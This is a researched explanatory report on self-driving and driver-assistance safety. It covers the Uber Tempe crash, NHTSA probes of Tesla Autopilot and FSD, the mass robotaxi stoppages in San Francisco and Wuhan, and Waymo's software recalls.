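On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

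The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
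| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Learned models normally do this kind of classification, and they make mistakes. Here, rules chosen by Uber's engineers made those mistakes much more dangerous. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not detect that the woman was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its supervisors to expect them.

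The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, without warning the supervisor, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent braking. By then the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limit, and it was not designed to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a crash. Instead, it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the error was silent until that alert.

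The supervisor was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same section of road during an earlier lap. Before the crash she looked down for about five seconds, then looked up with one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The average takeover time in urgent situations, 2.25 seconds, falls within that range, so even an attentive supervisor might have had little time to spare. Uber required supervisors to keep their hands and feet hovering over the controls, which should have helped.

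Uber had also removed other protections. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with that braking active, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British research centre, a standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

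About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing its supervisors but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of this supervisor. Uber knew phones were a problem because it had caught 18 supervisors using them in under a year. It had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

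The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. It described the supervisor's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. That history makes watching television at the wheel predictable, though it doesn't excuse it.

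### Tesla's Autopilot

Uber's supervisor was a trained employee, but millions of ordinary car owners now supervise driver-assistance systems. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. From August 2021 to April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive.

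NHTSA examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It set aside 377, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the evidence was inconclusive. In the largest remaining group, the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These 211 crashes killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

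| Time visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

So in more than half of these crashes, the driver had almost twice the average takeover time or longer. In 82% of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Slow reactions cannot explain most of these cases, so the drivers were probably not watching or were expecting the car to respond.

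Yet NHTSA found that these drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing engagement. It called Tesla an outlier among makers of similar systems for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use with few restrictions. If a driver tried to correct the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. In 111 crashes, drivers appeared to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the speed control stayed on. The name "Autopilot" may also have led drivers to trust the system too much.

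These numbers do not show how often drivers fail to catch errors, because a driver who brakes in time leaves no crash to investigate. They also do not show whether Autopilot raises or lowers the crash rate. Tesla publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot, but it learns mainly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes reported to US police in 2021. A fair comparison would need to include the missing crashes and have similar roads and drivers in both groups.

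Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December 2023. According to Teslarati, a news site for Tesla enthusiasts, the recall's over-the-air update added checks on the use of automatic steering away from controlled-access highways and near traffic lights or signs. It also suspended drivers from the feature if they repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

Four months later the regulator opened a review of whether the recall was enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes, with no recorded injuries, and concerns from early tests of updated cars. Owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall. Twenty crashes among two million cars show that the update did not eliminate the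 risk, but they cannot show whether it reduced it.

### Full Self-Driving under investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can also handle city streets and junctions. Despite its name, it is still driver assistance in privately owned cars. NHTSA has investigated two main concerns.

The first is poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras, and glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. NHTSA began investigating in October 2024. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA knew of nine crashes, one of them fatal. Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters that the agency was concerned that the software did not recognise when its cameras could not see properly, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash.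 At 120 km/h, a warning one second before impact leaves 33 metres, but the average driver needs 91 metres just to respond. Tesla has developed an update for the problem, but it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News.

The second concern is breaches of traffic law. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2,882,566 vehicles (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). Reuters (2025) counted 58 reports of cars driving through red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand for possible violations by January 2026, and it obtained more time to answer some of the agency's questions. Most of those records may be irrelevant, because Tesla's keyword search also picked up many unrelated incidents.

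In June 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation after a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies driver assistance was on, but a driver's statement does not establish what the software was doing. In October, the agency was considering a petition about speeding in school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the petition concerns about 1,000 of Tesla's robotaxis, not owners' cars. Investigations do not always lead to a recall. Electrek reports that NHTSA closed another Tesla case because incidents were few and minor, but stressed that this did not mean there was no defect.

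### Can better design keep drivers ready?

Carmakers can respond that supervision fails when they design it badly, and that they can improve the design. Driver monitoring systems check attention indirectly, by sensing the driver's hands on the wheel, or directly, with a camera that tracks the eyes. If the driver looks away for too long, the system sounds a warning and may eventually slow the car or turn off the automated control.

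The Tempe crash offers some support for this. Afterward, Uber installed a camera system that alerts the people in the car and a supervisor elsewhere when the driver looks away for several seconds. It would have reacted to the driver's 26.5-second glance more than 20 minutes before the crash. Uber also put a second employee back in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB said that the new monitoring and the second employee began to address the oversight failures.

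The Autopilot crashes show that a weak check on the driver's attention can give false reassurance, but they are not a fair test of stricter monitoring. NHTSA's comparison with other carmakers suggests that Tesla could have done better, but it compared designs and the circumstances of crashes, so it cannot show how many crashes stricter monitoring would prevent. Even a good camera can establish only where the driver is looking, not whether the driver is taking in what is there. Bainbridge noted a similar problem in industrial plants, where managers tried to keep operators alert by making them write down instrument readings, which people can do without taking in the numbers.

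Better warnings also help, though estimates of the benefit differ. Zhang and colleagues found that a request to take over cut response time by 0.58 seconds on average, and that sound or vibration worked better than a visual signal alone. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer review of 51 studies, links alerts to 65% shorter takeover times and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view, to 15% shorter ones. But software can warn the driver only if it detects a problem. In Tempe, Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and its one-second wait delayed the alert until 0.2 seconds before. People may also ignore warnings, as Knight Capital staff did with automated emails before the firm's 2012 loss.

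Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors, instead of inventing new kinds of alert. They also advise banning handheld devices wherever a driver might have to take over urgently, and training drivers for the handover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the wider habit of treating variation in human performance as a defect to control, because training, procedures and automation all rely on people adapting when conditions change. This adaptability is a reason to keep people involved in driving, but it does not make them faster in an emergency.

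Emergency braking reverses the roles, since the person drives and the software brakes if the person misses a hazard. This suits both better, because a long wait for a rare event does not make software less reliable. Driverless vehicles instead remove the human driver. Remote assistants can respond to a vehicle's requests for guidance, but they do not steer it and cannot catch an error that takes effect within a second or two. The vehicle therefore has to detect its own failures and stop safely.

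## Why have whole robotaxi fleets stopped in traffic?

A driverless vehicle has nobody inside to take over, so engineers give it a fallback called the minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, usually a stop, that it enters when it cannot continue safely, for instance because a sensor has failed. Stopping is normally a good default for one car. But in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, large numbers of robotaxis stopped on a single evening in each city, many of them in traffic lanes, creating a hazard and blocking traffic.

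### When stopping is safe

On a quiet street, other drivers can see a stopped car in time to steer around it, and its passenger can step out onto the pavement. On an elevated ring road, drivers approaching at 80 km/h cover 22 metres every second and don't expect a stopped car in their lane, and a passenger who gets out is standing in fast traffic. If a hundred cars stop, they can block several main roads at once, including the routes that tow trucks need to reach them.

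Even one car in the wrong place can do serious harm. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Leaving the lane before stopping is usually safer. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, told the US senator Edward Markey that a lorry that gets no reply from its remote staff would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The SAE standard that defines the levels of automation does not set a clear minimum, though the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for one for four years. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says a car arguably belongs at Level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than Level 4 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

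### What remote assistants do

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its remote assistants work from a shared pool rather than each watching a particular car. When the driving software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, which a dispatch system passes to a free assistant with the right certification. The assistant answers and returns to the pool. Questions range from whether a car needs cleaning to how it might get around an obstacle, and the software can reject the advice.

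Waymo says its assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software usually resolves the problem before they reply. This explains how about 70 assistants could support the whole fleet. Roughly half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. None of the seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey would disclose how often assistants step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so outsiders cannot judge whether 70 is enough.

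Assistants can also be wrong. The same Senate report cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. An operator that hurried its staff through a backlog might therefore prevent some delays but cause errors that are more dangerous than the delays.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its software to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles all stop and then take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

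Sometimes, though, the software also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited at the intersection for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission this sequence of events:

- **12:00:** The first signals go dark. For several hours the cars cross them without notable problems.
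- **About 15:00:** Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power.
- **About 17:00:** Confirmation requests rise far above the usual level and answers slow down. Some cars remain stationary at dark intersections.
- **About 17:55:** Waymo suspends the service and starts parking its cars or calling them back to depots.
- **The next day:** The service resumes, except where the power is still off.

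Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, placed the start of the trouble earlier. She told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that problems with the robotaxis began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. On the day of the problems, her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. California law was due to require such calls to be answered within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly.

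SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least three Waymo vehicles that got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire. That fire had cut the power, the dark signals held up the cars, and a car then held up a crew sent to fight the fire, so the cascade came back to its starting point. Among the cars, it was a common-cause failure, because they all followed the same rule and depended on the same assistants.

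### Counting the stopped cars

Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., the most widely quoted number from that day. California's regulator counts a stoppage event when a driverless vehicle cannot proceed without outside help for 120 seconds or more. Only 829 Waymo vehicles entered the area in that time, so they averaged about 1.9 stoppages each, and some must have stopped more than once. Several accounts confuse stoppages with vehicles; KQED and SFCTA, for example, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

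Waymo at first refused to give the number of stoppages, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later but warned that not all the stops happened at dark signals and that some were due to congestion or other drivers. But the count leaves out waits shorter than two minutes, and Waymo has declined to say how long its cars blocked traffic. Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

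More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles and that first responders moved two. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, including the two vehicles first responders moved.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Koopman thought the company could not handle so many requests at once and should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo's later figures mostly support this view. The cars generally recognised the dark signals, and nearly all could still drive. Nothing published suggests that a learned model misread the scene.

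But operations and software are hard to separate completely. The software made a car wait for confirmation, on the assumption that an assistant would soon be free, and Waymo kept this rule as its fleet grew. At the hearing, Waymo's staff said they had not stopped the service earlier because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. The first is a fair reason to complete trips already under way, but not to accept new ones.

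### How a backlog grows

A queue forms whenever requests arrive faster than staff can clear them. Waymo does not publish its request rates, so every number in this example except the 70 assistants is an assumption. Suppose each assistant clears one request a minute, in order of arrival, and 90 requests arrive every minute for half an hour:

- Requests received: 90 × 30 = 2,700
- Requests cleared: 70 × 30 = 2,100
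- Requests left waiting: 2,700 − 2,100 = 600
- Wait for the last request: 600 ÷ 70 = 8.6 minutes

The wait grows by about 17 seconds with each minute that passes. After seven minutes, every new request waits more than two minutes, long enough for California's regulator to count a stoppage. Small differences in the arrival rate have large effects:

| Requests per minute | Left waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the last request |
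|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | None |
| 80 | 300 | 4.3 minutes |
| 90 | 600 | 8.6 minutes |
| 120 | 1,500 | 21.4 minutes |

The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests drop from 90 to 60 a minute after half an hour, the assistants reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute and need another hour to clear it.

The example favors Waymo by treating all 70 assistants as available. They serve the whole fleet, so some would have been answering cars in Phoenix or Los Angeles, and others might not have been certified for this type of request. But the example also overstates how long the queue would get, because a car that is already waiting does not reach another intersection and ask again. With 829 cars in the area, the queue would level off well before 1,500.

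Smith points out that a poor system for sorting requests can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Photographs from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the request from the car at the front is tenth in the queue, answering the nine cars behind it first does not help, because they cannot move. Staff need to treat the cars as a group to clear such a jam, but Smith suspects that companies often handle each one separately.

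Waymo's main fixes reduce the number of requests. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request fewer confirmations. In the example, cutting requests from 90 to 60 a minute would prevent the queue without adding assistants. However, cars would cross more dark intersections without human confirmation.

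Waymo also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and begun to rank problems by urgency, but it would not say how many people it had added. In May 2026, at the request of the regulator's staff, it gave more details of how it protects riders during disruptions (Huneycutt, 2026). Koopman raised the case of an earthquake, which could also damage roads and phone networks. These measures suit that case less well than another blackout. A car without a connection cannot contact anyone for help. Waymo says its cars would then keep driving until they found a suitable place to pull over, but Markey's office observes that this assumes they can get there without guidance.

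### The Wuhan outage

The failure in Wuhan may have been of that kind. The city, in central China, is the largest driverless operating area of Baidu's Apollo Go. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, the police said that a number of cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move. They suspected a "system failure", reported no injuries and said that the investigation was continuing. They did not say which system had failed or how many cars had stopped.

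The counts come from other sources and do not agree:

- A traffic officer said in a video published by the Shanghai outlet The Paper that at least 100 vehicles were affected, as Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) relates.
- The Chinese technology commentator 数智研究社, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100.
- Bloomberg wrote of "dozens" and of "more than 100" in the same article, attributing the higher figure to Chinese media.

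About 100 is therefore a reasonable but unofficial estimate. Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so it is unclear whether the fault affected the whole fleet.

A robotaxi that stops in a live lane can strand its passengers in traffic. Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the traffic, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Videos showed other drivers running into the back of stopped robotaxis.

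Another passenger had an easier time. The screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, but the passenger used the emergency button to reach an employee, who mentioned a network fault and suggested leaving the car. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats this account from the Chinese outlet Red Star News.

Most of the press concluded that the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software, since so many cars had stopped together. By July, 数智研究社 was stating as fact that the lost link had triggered the cars' minimal risk response, but cited no evidence. The messages to passengers fit this explanation, as does Lu's report that the car eventually left the main carriageway once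 its emergency system responded, which suggests that the car could still drive. But a faulty update or a bad file sent to every car could also stop them together, and a customer service agent might call almost any failure a network fault.

Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the findings of its investigation into Baidu's outage, but FintecDaily reported that neither the cause nor the details of any repair were public by early September, five months later. It is therefore impossible to say whether ordinary code, a learned model or network equipment failed first.

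If the cars did lose their link, one fault broke the connection and a second, in the cars' design, made them stop in the lane. Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. China's draft safety standard, completed in June, would require a car's own software to cope when communication fails. San Francisco's cars had a working connection but too few people at the other end. In both cases, cars that could probably still drive stayed where they were.

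### China's permit halt and the return to service

Apollo Go's customer service told Wang that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but on 1 April it confirmed that the company had stopped taking orders throughout the city. In late April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, carried by The Star, 2026). Its unnamed sources said that three agencies, including the industry ministry, had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own operations. Companies, including Apollo Go's competitors, could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new trials or enter new cities.

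Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report, and the ministries did not respond, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. The halt applied only to new permits, and Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. China had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs, so safety was not regulators' only reason for slowing the industry.

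The industry-wide review finished in late June, and permits gradually resumed in some cities, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents had been posting pictures of Apollo Go cars on the road since early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, people could book rides again in three districts, 凤凰网科技 reported in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

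When service resumed, the cars kept to suburban roads and away from the busy centre, and some users in Caidian, one of the three districts, waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its booking app, which now lists network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that riders accept by placing an order.

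## What do vehicle recalls show about software errors and their repair?

The outages in San Francisco and Wuhan were visible because the cars stopped. More often, a robotaxi with faulty software keeps driving and makes the same wrong decision wherever the same situation arises. In the United States, the best public evidence of such faults comes from recalls, because a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA what went wrong, how many vehicles have the fault and how it will repair them.

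### How a software recall works

A recall is legally a formal report of a safety defect together with a free repair. For software, the repair may be an over-the-air update, so the owner may not need to take the car anywhere. The manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of deciding that it exists. NHTSA then publishes the report and tracks the repair. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA requires eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones, and an amended report when the company has a final remedy.

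The five-day reporting period starts when the company decides that a defect exists, not at the first incident, and the company can repair the cars before it reports. For a dangerous fault, repairing first is the right order. The company must still report the defect afterwards because the cars had it while they were on the road, and the report gives NHTSA a basis for checking whether the repair worked. Companies often call such recalls voluntary, which means only that NHTSA did not have to order them.

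Waymo's first recall followed two crashes in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A Waymo car struck a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck faced in different directions. The company had updated every car by 12 January 2024 and filed the recall a month later. Both cars ran the same software, so this was a small-scale common-cause failure.

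Waymo has since filed seven more recalls. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* gives the count up to June 2026. The earlier ones include recalls over a telephone pole and over chains and gates (The American Bazaar, 2026).

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Repair at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Misjudged the path of a towed truck | 444 | Finished |
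| June 2024 | Hit a telephone pole | 672 | Finished |
| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | Finished |
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | Finished |
| May 2026 | Drove into flooded lanes | 3,791 | Temporary limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update not yet complete |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No update yet, cars kept off freeways |
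| November 2026 | Mishandled police directions at junctions | 4,488 | Finished |

Each Waymo recall covered more vehicles than the last, mainly because the fleet was growing. Each covered all or most of the company's driverless cars, so the totals are a poor guide to how serious each fault was. When a factory fits a bad batch of brake parts, the manufacturer may estimate that only a few percent of the recalled cars have the defect. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect in its recalls of December 2025 and of May and June 2026.

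### The school-bus fault

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars generally did so until the autumn of 2025. Waymo explains the change in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no known problem with stopped school buses before a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car drive on to clear the way while the bus's stop arm was still out.

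This was a regression, an error that an update introduces into behaviour that previously worked. Developers usually train models to predict what other road users will do. A preference for keeping out of the way could be ordinary code or part of a model, and Waymo does not specify which it was here. The fault came from the interaction between the new predictions and this older feature, so a test of the predictions alone could have shown an improvement, and a test of the older feature alone would have shown it working as intended. The error was also silent, because the car's sensors were working and the software treated its decision as valid.

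Waymo's chronology shows how long detection and repair took:

- **Mid-September 2025:** The release reaches most of the fleet.
- **22 September:** A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it. Waymo finds this event through its own monitoring, and later identifies it as the first known case.
- **October:** Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause.
- **30 October:** Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule.
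- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo updates the cars in stages.
- **2 December:** Its Safety Board, having looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, decides on a recall.
- **10 December:** The date of the recall report.

The repair was complete 56 days after the first known event and more than three weeks before the date on the report. Police and school authorities had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, before every car had the update. Waymo knew of no collisions. Updating every car at once might have prevented that last citation, but it would also have risked spreading a new error.

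Both Waymo's monitoring and an NHTSA investigation pushed the repair along. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) attributes the investigation, which opened on 17 October, to media reports. A video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a bus while children were getting off. The committee ordered the hotfix 13 days after the investigation opened.

### School buses after the repair

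Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the update. The Austin school district reported five violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News. Some of the November cases may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but the December one came two weeks after Waymo had finished updating its cars. The company still considered its fixes sufficient and declined the district's request to suspend service near schools, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

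The same violation can also result from a remote assistant's error. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct a case from 12 January 2026 in Austin. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

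The Waymo car had stopped correctly, so this was not simply a repeat of the previous autumn's fault. The software was uncertain about a bus with flashing red lights and accepted a wrong answer from a person. An update to how the car weighs priority vehicles could not correct either problem. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

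On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. The same kind of review followed Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

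The repair may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it, because the later period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year then passed before NHTSA opened its query. Suppose there had been 100 incidents, 40 before the repair and 60 after it. Even if the later period contained only eight months of school, the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to 7.5. The fleet also grew, so the improvement per car would be even larger.

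The real numbers might show a smaller improvement or none. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If that is right, later changes may have worked better than the November update, though a citation requires somebody to see or film the violation and report it. The evidence is enough to conclude that the recall did not end the problem, but not to say how much it reduced it.

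### Construction zones and the return to the freeway

The construction-zone fault also recurred after an attempted fix, this time with cars travelling at higher speeds. On 11 April 2026, one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

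In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. For instance, a car might treat slow traffic ahead as the greater danger and drive through a gap between cones to avoid it. A learned model normally recognises construction zones, but either kind of software could make the choice between hazards.

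This time, no particular update caused the problem. The school-bus recall covered software released over 11 weeks, while this one went back to March 2022. The older software had apparently never handled such closures reliably, and the weakness became visible once cars encountered enough of them on freeways. Waymo therefore could not fix the problem by returning to an earlier version.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May. It decided on a recall on 8 June and reported it on 12 June (NHTSA, 2026). On 16 June it began sending out an update that improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. It began restoring freeway service on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software. There had been no collisions or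 injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

All 3,871 vehicles in this recall received the remedy within two weeks, a complete success by the usual measure. Owners of ordinary cars often ignore recall letters for years. But Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November to make its cars less likely to encounter closed lanes, but three cars then drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

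The known entries total 13 in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. The fleet was larger in the autumn and may have driven many more freeway miles. If the miles had doubled, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than half. Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage for these periods, so the effect of the June repair is uncertain. Unlike replacing a cracked part, updating driving behaviour can make an error rarer without removing it, and the reduction can be measured only through further driving.

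### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers both public rides and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two recent incidents that the DMV cited. Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

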